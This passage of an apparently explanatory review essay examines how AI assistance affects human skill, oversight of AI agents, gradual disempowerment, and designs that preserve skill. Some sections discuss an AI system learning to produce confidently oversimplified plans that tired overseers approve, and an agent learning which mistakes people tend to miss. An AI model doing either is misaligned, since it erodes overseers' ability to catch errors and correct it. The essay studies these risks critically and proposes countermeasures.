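A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), compared how well 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much AI improved a radiologist's readings. Skilled radiologists might still be better at rejecting wrong advice, if they also gain less from good advice and the two effects offset each other.

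Yu and colleagues also found a source of bias in such studies. When they measured unaided skill and the benefit of AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. Much of this was regression to the mean, and the association was no longer significant when they used different X-rays for the two measurements.

None of these experiments assigned skill at random, and experts differ from novices in more than skill. Researchers could test the effect of skill directly by teaching some novices to do a task alone and others to do it with an assistant, then giving both groups advice with planted errors. The existing evidence makes it likely that skill helps people catch errors, but it can't show how many more they would miss after a given loss of skill.

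### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can read them, and keep asking for permission to continue. Users get tired and start approving requests without much thought. Long use of AI also weakens the critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the task that users need to catch mistakes.

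If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work when it trains an AI system, tired overseers will reward whatever is easiest to approve. The system may then learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

The paper contains no new data, and the evidence supports some steps of its argument better than others. Developers report losing focus while supervising coding agents, and research on automation has long found that people monitor reliable systems poorly. But much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from people who used AI to do tasks, not from people who supervised an agent for months. The effects may differ, because someone who reads an agent's code all day still practises part of a programmer's job. In colonoscopy, where doctors kept working alongside the software, the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak.

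The paper calls the training loop "potential". Sharma and colleagues found that users liked conversations with more disempowerment potential. This supports one part of the loop, that approval is a poor measure of good judgement, but it doesn't show that tired overseers have made any system harder to oversee.

Researchers also have to distinguish fatigue from lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer catches them, which could help researchers make this distinction. If people catch fewer errors late in the day but recover by morning, they are tired. If after six months they also catch fewer in the morning, when they are rested, their skill or habits have probably changed.

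### From giving advice to acting alone

Most of the experiments on wrong advice involved a single judgement, and in several of them, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer. People overseeing an AI agent usually have no answer of their own to compare with the result. They may also have to find one bad step among dozens, after the agent has deleted a file or sent a payment.

Suppose an agent's task takes 50 steps and errors at each step are independent. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, only about 36% of its runs will be free of errors. The overseer will see mistakes in most runs and have good reason to stay alert. At 99.9% per step, about 95% of runs will be free of errors. The overseer will then see a faulty run only about once in 20, get little practice at recognising one, and have good reason to expect the next run to be fine.

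Even so, the better agent may do less damage. If the first agent's overseer catches 80% of its faulty runs, about 13% of all its runs will contain an uncaught error. If the second agent's overseer catches only 20%, about 4% will. Weaker oversight can therefore still leave fewer mistakes overall. It becomes dangerous if the remaining mistakes are much more serious, or if an agent learns which mistakes people tend to miss.

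Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also expect agents to change faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

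People's own skill at a task may seem to matter little once AI does it better. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, so a physician who overrules one may do more harm than good.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 92% of patients correctly and a physician 74%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the AI about 80% of the time, so overruling it whenever they disagree would be a bad policy. But in about 6% of all cases the physician is right and the AI is wrong, so her skill is still useful if she can tell which disagreements to investigate.

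AI might help people oversee it by explaining its reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately when GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step, even though the researchers left its mistakes in. But the evidence on explanations is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

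Human skill can also affect how well the AI performs. In *The Expertise Paradox*, language models suggested diagnoses from readers' written descriptions of brain scans. They did best with descriptions by specialist neuroradiologists, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 79–84% of cases. The specialists' advantage could disappear with a model that reads the scans well itself.

A more lasting reply to the objection is that someone must still judge whatever does the checking. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one patient at a time could not have worked this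 out, however good their bedside skills, because it took records of many patients and what happened to them.

Such records don't always exist. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, the most reliable test was available for only one of the 20 patients, so the researchers treated the answers that two senior neuroradiologists agreed on as correct. A hospital may need only a few people who can read a scan that well without AI, but they need enough unaided practice to stay good at it.

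## Whether the evidence supports gradual disempowerment

Some researchers fear that people in general will end up with little say over the economy, culture or government. That would be much harder to repair than the loss of skill at a hospital whose doctors can no longer read scans without AI, because the hospital could train new doctors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses an older term, enfeeblement, for a related worry, that people increasingly depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. It classes enfeeblement as a risk to society as a whole, alongside mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

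Unlike enfeeblement, gradual disempowerment could happen even if nobody got worse at anything. The experiments on motivation and skill are therefore only indirect evidence about it. So far they give it little support, but they don't count against it either.

### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
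2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work, thought and cooperation.
3. AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply. Firms and states that keep people in charge would lose out to rivals that don't, so even reluctant ones would come under pressure to follow.
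4. The less these systems need people, the less reason they have to serve them.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The fourth step works differently in each system. In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose much of their influence as customers. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas. Governments have had to worry that soldiers and police might refuse an order, but would have less to fear from automated forces.

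The fifth step addresses the hope that one system will fix another's problems. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit complains in the essay *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that people often respond to a problem in one system by pointing to another. They expect the state to fix the economy, culture to fix the state, and so on, although all of these systems would depend less on people.

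None of the six steps involves a loss of skill. Even if every translator stayed as good as ever, most clients would stop hiring them if an AI translated equally well at a hundredth of the price, and a strike by translators would then have little effect.

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with history and economics, not experiments. Their closest real-world parallel is the rentier state, which funds itself from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. Such states can be less responsive to the public. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the state needs less money from its citizens.

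*Gradual Disempowerment* also notes that workers' share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. The paper uses this figure to show how much the economy depends on people, but it also means that the large-scale replacement the paper warns about had not yet appeared in the data. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These measures would test the hypothesis more directly than people's scores on unaided quizzes.

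### When losing a skill means losing power

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deskilling from disempowerment. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. So forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS, but someone who can no longer tell whether a politician's figures add up may vote for things they don't want.

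The GPS example works only if the signal stays available. If someone jams it, a sailor who can't navigate by the stars may be unable to find port. Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends partly on who controls the replacement and what happens when it fails.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's power to change outcomes. Sharma and colleagues leave this power out of their definition, under which even a prisoner can count as empowered. A whole population could do well on their measure and still have no influence over its government or economy, so the low rates they found in 1.5 million conversations are not evidence against gradual disempowerment.

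### How individual effects could contribute

Losing skills could make people worse at overseeing AI. Experiments with radiologists suggest that people with less expertise miss more of an AI's errors. But missed errors shift power only if they consistently favour some interests over others. An AI that overlooks tumours at random harms patients without changing whose interests the hospital serves. One that always favoured the most profitable treatment would change that, and doctors would need some skill to notice the bias.

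Nobody has shown that overseers who have lost skills miss this kind of bias. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely. If they are right, people would be unable to oversee these systems closely even if everyone kept their skills.

People might also become less willing to contest decisions. In the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who had just lost access to an AI assistant skipped somewhat more problems than people who had never had one. But someone wrongly refused a disability benefit has a much stronger reason to persist than someone solving fraction problems with nothing at stake.

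Sharma and colleagues found more striking deference in some users, who asked Claude's permission for basic decisions and told it things like "you know better than me". This doesn't show whether they also defer to a landlord or a government office. There is no study of whether heavy AI users complain, appeal or protest less than they otherwise would. They might do so more, since an assistant can draft the appeal.

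Third, too few people may be able to do the work themselves. Trials show that assistants can stop learners from acquiring skills, and some firms that adopted AI have hired fewer juniors. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. If so, the expectation alone could cause a shortage of skilled people, which would make the switch to AI necessary.

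Skills give people bargaining power only while somebody needs those skills, so a shortage of skilled people matters most where it makes dependence on AI hard to reverse. A city that can still process housing claims by hand can threaten to cancel its contract with an AI supplier. Once the staff who can do that work leave, the city has to accept the supplier's terms. Mathematical models show how such dependence could reinforce itself, but there are no good measurements of how fast institutions lose the ability to work without AI.

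Finally, when people delegate choices to AI, those choices could fail to reflect their values. Slanted writing suggestions have shifted people's opinions in experiments, and some Claude users regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them. Sharma and colleagues connect such cases to gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, an increasing amount of important work will express values that people don't hold.

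Politics could be an early example, since Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. But the argument needs evidence that the teams' work differs from people's own in a consistent direction, and that teams whose work differs more still win. The conversation data don't show either. Conversations about relationships carried far more risk than those about software, and the software conversations are closer to the work such teams would do. To test the argument more directly, a legislator's staff could draft some speeches with AI and others without. The legislator, without knowing which were which, would then say how well each one reflects their views.

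### An estimate of institutional skill loss

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments will delegate more to AI until they can no longer challenge its decisions, because they attend to visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks ("policy myopia"). Sahoo estimates that this loss of institutional skills will become irreversible within 15–20 years.

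In slightly simplified notation, the central equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Here C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions it delegates. U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from full delegation, at 8%, and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 9%. An institution that delegates every decision and never uses this capacity would lose 17% of what remains each year and have about 6% left after 15 years.

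The equation doesn't let an institution regain capacity by hiring or training people, so C can only fall or stay level, and any loss is irreversible. Sahoo tried slower and faster rates, reached a point of no return after anywhere from 8 to 50 years, and concluded that its existence doesn't depend on the rates. The equation guarantees this result if delegation continues, because any positive rate will eventually take C below any threshold.

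The sources cited for the rates themselves seem not to support them, though a title doesn't reveal everything in a paper. Sahoo says that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, and cites a 2009 paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. For the claim that organisations lose 10–15% of their capability with each significant change of role, Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the beast* (2021), which Kulveit and colleagues describe as an argument that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. Another rate, for organisations that lose experienced managers, comes from a paper on whether diverse management teams help firms expand abroad.

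Sahoo also cites a loss of 10–15% a month in support of an annual rate of 10–15%, but a monthly loss of that size would compound to roughly 72–86% a year.

As a check against history, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. These figures imply a total federal budget of less than $180 billion, but the actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about AI, which can hardly have driven federal budgets for most of that period. The estimate of 15–20 years therefore has no sound empirical basis.

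### Whether everyone would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the argument's logic more convincing than its conclusion. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who by default are people. These people could have AI systems invest for them, and their spending would still influence what culture gets made.

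Davidson also doubts that the leaders of states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, because they could ask truthful AI advisers whether this was about to happen and are few enough to agree on a response. He therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people didn't intend. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

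Kulveit replied in the comments that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how to spend it, though earlier monarchs had a large say. Officials could likewise remain formally in charge of AI systems that in practice serve the institution. Wealth might not protect people from cultural change either, because culture shapes what wealthy people want.

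Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed. If that is the right comparison, AI systems would have to take power by force somewhere before people elsewhere gave in peacefully. That is closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

For most people, this disagreement matters less than it seems. Davidson agrees that states could lose interest in citizens whose work they don't need, and that business executives, officials and owners of capital could gain at everyone else's expense. People with neither shares nor office would lose influence whichever side is right. Whether the powerful would lose it too depends on how honest their AI advisers are and how fiercely states and companies compete, and neither side has data on these factors.

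Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI. Kulveit questions whose interests that AI would serve. A powerful company or government would probably have built it, after years in which weaker AI had made people less important to that institution. This concern is a reason to start early, but it doesn't prove that a later response would fail.

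### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as onlookers, describing many ways in which a loss of influence could reinforce itself and almost none in which public alarm could slow it. People are already resisting, through hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

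These examples make passive acceptance unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would work. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. They also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. If they are right, resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on people.

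Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, so a single worldwide loss of influence is less likely. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some divergence too, but fear that if countries that limit AI grow more slowly, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least say. Much of the argument depends on how much growth a country would sacrifice by keeping people in charge, which is unknown.

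### Delegating by choice

AI assistance can also give people more influence. A tenant who struggles with formal English could use an assistant to understand her lease and challenge an unlawful eviction. She may learn nothing about housing law, but she can act on her own behalf where she couldn't before. Sharma and colleagues count new abilities of this kind as empowering.

Choosing to delegate can be an exercise of agency, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice. Davidson applies the same reasoning to whole societies. He argues that because people are often selfish and incompetent, handing decisions to AI that shares their aims could increase their effective control over events, and refusing could be "a grave mistake". Among other measures, Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with competitors.

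But competition can turn a free choice into one that people can't take back. A small law firm might let AI draft its contracts because the partners prefer other work. If its rivals do the same and cut their prices, the firm can't return to drafting by hand without losing clients, even though no firm chose to make AI drafting a necessity.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should delegate to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual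 handover a "terrible idea".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He added that his rivals were also automating increasingly complex work.

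The distinction is clear enough for any one task. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies and governments hand AI one task after another, each for a good reason, until people's decisions no longer make much difference. This can happen without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

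## Assistant designs and work routines that preserve skill

An institution can take work back from AI only while some of its people can still do that work. Whether they keep the ability depends partly on how much their assistants leave them to do and how often they work without AI. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people build an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that studying finished results is no substitute. The paper offers no experiment, but its idea helps explain why two assistants built on the same model can affect skill differently if one attempts and revises for the user and the other has the user do that work.

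### Hints in place of answers

*Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes PeteChat, a university assistant that gives step-by-step hints rather than the solution when a student's question resembles a current assignment. The hints follow the instructor's method and come with a reminder of the academic integrity rules, and the student still has to do the work the assignment is meant to teach.

In the Turkish maths trial, hints prevented the loss that came with ready-made answers, but students who got hints did no better than those who practised without AI. Other results are more favourable. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment in which students learned about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from hints written by people. In another experiment, an AI tutor taught university physics better than active learning in class. That tutor followed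 established teaching practices, so it may have succeeded for reasons other than withholding answers.

Hints can also fail to help the students who most need support, as the theory of desirable difficulties predicts. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated less proficient students and made them rely on the system more.

Several AI companies offer hints as an option. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains a concept gradually while checking the user's understanding. Claude has a similar Learning Mode. In an informal test reported in *TeachLM* (2025), the three modes sometimes gave away answers and often overlooked the learner's situation. The test used 2025 models, so current versions may do better.

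### The user's own attempt first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgements so that they think before accepting a machine's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

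Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
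| Cognitive forcing (all three versions) | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions. Its three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that answering first works better than a short wait. Across all the meals, people were about as accurate with forcing as when they saw the suggestion at once (57% versus 56%), apparently because forcing also led them to reject some good suggestions.

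On average, participants in the experiment only mildly disliked the designs that helped them most, although the experiment is well known for finding this dislike. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that was not significant. They found the forcing versions more complex, but they preferred either kind of help to none. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

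Buçinca and colleagues measured people's answers only while the AI was available. The essay experiment *Borrowed or kept?* provides some evidence on unaided skill, because people who drafted a position before seeing AI text showed no clear loss later. Making the first attempt may also protect interest in the work, since students in the creative-writing experiment were more satisfied when they supplied the idea themselves.

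A system can also ask users to reflect on their answers. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a large biology course in which students had to explain each answer and state their confidence in it to get AI feedback. Students said they carried the habit into their real exams, but these self-reports don't show that they learned more.

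AI agents often give users a plan rather than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before they could judge the draft, some answered short questions about assumptions hidden in the plan, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither.

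Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and they did not increase mental load. Combining them with what-if questions brought no further benefit. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, however, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one. The task is closer to oversight than replacing ingredients is, but each participant reviewed a few documents rather than hours of an agent's work.

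### Making help slightly costly

Charging for help should make people try longer before they ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 people who solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again.

During the middle phase, people with access could click a button that revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved. One group paid 1.5 cents per click and another paid 2.7 cents.

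| | No AI | Higher price | Lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests for help | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The pattern fits the idea that cheap help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The differences in requests and gains were significant only under a lenient one-sided test with a 10% threshold. The clearest result is that people who had paid the lower price were slower in the last phase than either of the other groups, though no less accurate.

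About 40% of those with access never asked for help, which left less use for the price to affect. The button's help was also always correct, so the experiment can't show whether a price makes people more careful about bad advice.

How long people worked before asking for help predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. Each additional minute of independent work, out of 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions in the last phase. People chose when to ask, so those who waited may just have been more eager to learn. An experiment could test whether the delay itself helps by randomly assigning some people to work without help for the first minute of each puzzle.

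Penalizing some requests for help may also discourage requests that would teach people something. Maier and colleagues gave some people 10 points for solving a fraction problem alone or with general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. These people used the assistant less, but they did not request significantly fewer complete answers or do better on the unaided test. They also seemed to request less guidance, although asking for it did not lower their score.

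### AI as a coach

A coach leaves the whole task to the person and comments on the result. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans comfort an AI playing someone in trouble, such as someone who had just lost their job. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. After the first two, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched a short video by a human coach, some got both and some got neither.

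A language model scored the conversations. It gave credit for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding. It took off points for unwanted advice, changing the subject to oneself and dismissing feelings. Compared with practice alone, the AI coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the two together by 1.26.

The participants wrote their later replies without the coach's help, so their unaided performance had improved. They seldom copied its suggestions, and a complete recommended phrase appeared in only 1.3% of conversations after AI coaching. Outside feedback may be especially useful for this skill because people are so poor at judging their own performance. Participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of conversations, but the model rated them as doing so effectively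 in only 9%.

The gain is less dramatic than 0.98 suggests. The coach taught the behaviours that the scoring rewarded. Only 22% of the people it coached improved by clearly more than measurement error, compared with 3% of those who practised without feedback. Independent human raters did tend to prefer higher-scoring conversations. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted model implies about 58% for a gain of that size.

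The experiment also took place in one session, so it doesn't show whether people would comfort a friend better a month later. The videos totaled 90 seconds and had more than half the coach's effect, so an employer might reasonably start with them.

### When reflective questions are too little

A coach can tell people what to change or ask questions that help them work it out. Asking questions leaves more of the thinking to them, but they may not act on the questions. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in AI feedback to 329 students over a semester of a design and programming course. The feedback was on study materials the students wrote, such as multiple-choice questions.

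Direct feedback might tell a student to replace a weak wrong answer with a more plausible one, and suggest the wording. Reflective feedback might ask whether any of the wrong answers stood out. A third group received a mixture of the two. According to Fan, the odds that students revised their work were 2.93 times as high after direct feedback as after purely reflective feedback. Students who received the mixture revised most often, in 27.5% of cases.

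Novices may recognise that a question points to a problem without knowing how to fix it. The finished work was of similar quality in all three groups, so the extra revisions had no obvious benefit. The trial shows that reflective questions can fail to prompt action, but the researchers didn't test what students could later do without feedback, so it doesn't show that students learn less from them.

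### Showing people how much they delegate

Maier and colleagues also tried leaving the assistant unchanged and telling people how they were using it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about what they had asked for, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next time, but it did not tell them to ask for less. A bar showed how much of the working they had done themselves, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

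Among the 558 people with an assistant, those who saw the messages requested the complete answer on about 12% of problems, and the rest did so on 16%. On the later unaided test, those who saw the messages solved about 66% of the problems and the rest solved 60%. People who had practised without AI solved 65%, so the messages seem to have prevented a loss rather than produced an advantage.

Both effects are uncertain. They were significant when the researchers tested only for improvement, as they had announced in advance, but a test for effects in either direction would give p-values of about 0.05 for requests and 0.06 for test scores.

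It is also unclear why the messages worked. They did not make people noticeably better at predicting their scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. They may have acted as a reminder or a mild reproach, and people could learn to ignore either after a few weeks. The experiment had only ten practice problems, too few to test this. Still, the messages don't restrict what users can do, so users have less reason to avoid them than to avoid an assistant that withholds answers.

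### When people avoid the friction

All of these designs depend on people tolerating them. Someone who wants an answer can turn off a study mode or open another assistant. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) concedes that a determined student can always retype the problem elsewhere, so the developers aim to make their tutor the easiest option.

It is unclear how many people choose study modes and how many later switch them off. Figures on ordinary assistants suggest that demand for shortcuts is large. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations. In about 47% of them, the student gave an instruction and got a result with little further engagement, though some of these requests were probably harmless. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 46% used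 AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

A good design can lose most of its benefit if few people use it. Suppose ready-made answers lower exam grades by 17% and hints don't lower them at all. If only one student in five sticks to hints, the average loss across the class falls from 17% to about 14%.

Building thinking into the normal steps of a task may work better than offering it as an extra. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a feedback system used by 13,037 students. One version required students to pick out suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them with the AI. These students had an estimated 26.2% chance of taking up the feedback, compared with 14.1% for students who simply received comments.

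When a conversation with the AI was available but optional, the figure was 0.1%. Adding an option is unlikely to have led almost everyone to ignore comments they would otherwise have used, so the systems probably differed in other ways, or in what counted as uptake. Successive groups of students also used the different versions, without random assignment. Still, the result suggests that few students will start a helpful conversation with the AI if it is optional.

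A default is a gentler way to discourage shortcuts, and most people in the fraction experiment never overrode theirs. Teachers and employers can go further by setting the default for everyone. Unaided exams also give students a reason to accept hints, although the chess players still revealed the best move when they knew it would hurt their learning.

### Scheduled work without AI

Another approach is to leave the assistant as it is and set aside time to work without it. Airlines have long faced this problem. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert that encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate, for example when the workload is low.

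The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with mental tasks than with the controls, so hand-flying may not exercise the skills most at risk. Practice should therefore include the mental work that automation took over. A financial analyst, for example, would interpret the figures before asking an AI.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. In their own trial, inexperienced endoscopists retained no clear benefit from using detection software, although they had received standard training in assessing polyps and using the software. Such a curriculum therefore can't rely on the software to teach endoscopists.

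The best field evidence for alternating between assisted and unaided work comes from the Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms, where unaided detection did not decline. But the study had no comparison group that used AI in every room, so it can't show that the alternation preserved skill.

Researchers also don't know how much unaided work people need, and the 20% rule that Park and colleagues drew from their simulation is not a reliable guide. The right amount probably depends on the skill and the person's experience.

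Unaided practice can also harm the people who depend on the work. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, then doctors who work without it on some days to maintain their skills are more likely to miss adenomas in the patients they examine on those days. A radiologist can largely avoid this by reading each scan alone before turning on the AI. An endoscopist can't easily examine a patient twice, but could practise on recorded procedures.

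### Routines for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 measures to keep overseers competent and attentive. They didn't test these measures, but some resemble designs that others have tested. For example, the accountant who oversees an agent that pays invoices could record her own view of a doubtful invoice before seeing the agent's, much as participants in the meal experiment answered first. The system could also ask her what assumption an approval depends on, a question similar to the one that worked best for Ghosh and colleagues.

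Too many such checks would tire overseers further. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent handle minor actions alone and grouping related changes so the overseer can judge them together. Software could check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether the invoice total adds up, leaving the accountant more attention for an unfamiliar supplier.

Other proposals would have overseers take enforced breaks, share long tasks in shifts and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Overseers would also regularly do the underlying job without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. Training in how to evaluate AI output is probably not enough by itself, since ChatGPT's errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had taken such a course.

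Companies could also monitor the overseers. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, the overseers may have stopped paying attention or become quicker at the job. Planting known errors in the agent's work would test this more directly, but a company would need to plant about 80 in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to rate performance.

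Finally, overseers need a reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and not to assign oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. If the accountant's bonus depends on how many invoices she clears, more skill won't make her question one.

### Evidence for each design

In the table, "over-reliance" means following an AI when it is wrong or its work isn't ready.

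| Design | Preserved unaided skill? | Reduced over-reliance? | Tested on oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints in place of answers | Yes, on an exam straight after practice | Not tested | No |
| Own attempt first | Yes, in one essay experiment | Yes | No |
| A 30-second wait, or a button to see the advice | Not tested | Yes | No |
| Questions about an AI's plan | Not tested | Yes | Partly: people reviewed plans and drafts |
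| A small price per request | Weak evidence | Not tested | No |
| Points for using less help | No sign of a benefit | Not tested | No |
| AI coach | Improved it within one session | Not tested | No |
| Purely reflective feedback | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Messages about delegation | Probably, within one session | Not tested | No |
| Alternating assisted and unaided work | No decline at one hospital, but no suitable comparison group | Not tested | No |
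| Planted errors, breaks and separate roles for overseers | Not tested | Not tested | No, only proposed |

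## How assistants are trained to treat reliance

Without a study mode or a workplace routine, an assistant behaves as its developer trained it to. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give answers that people like. People rate or compare answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on artificial examples based on written principles, but human feedback is still central.

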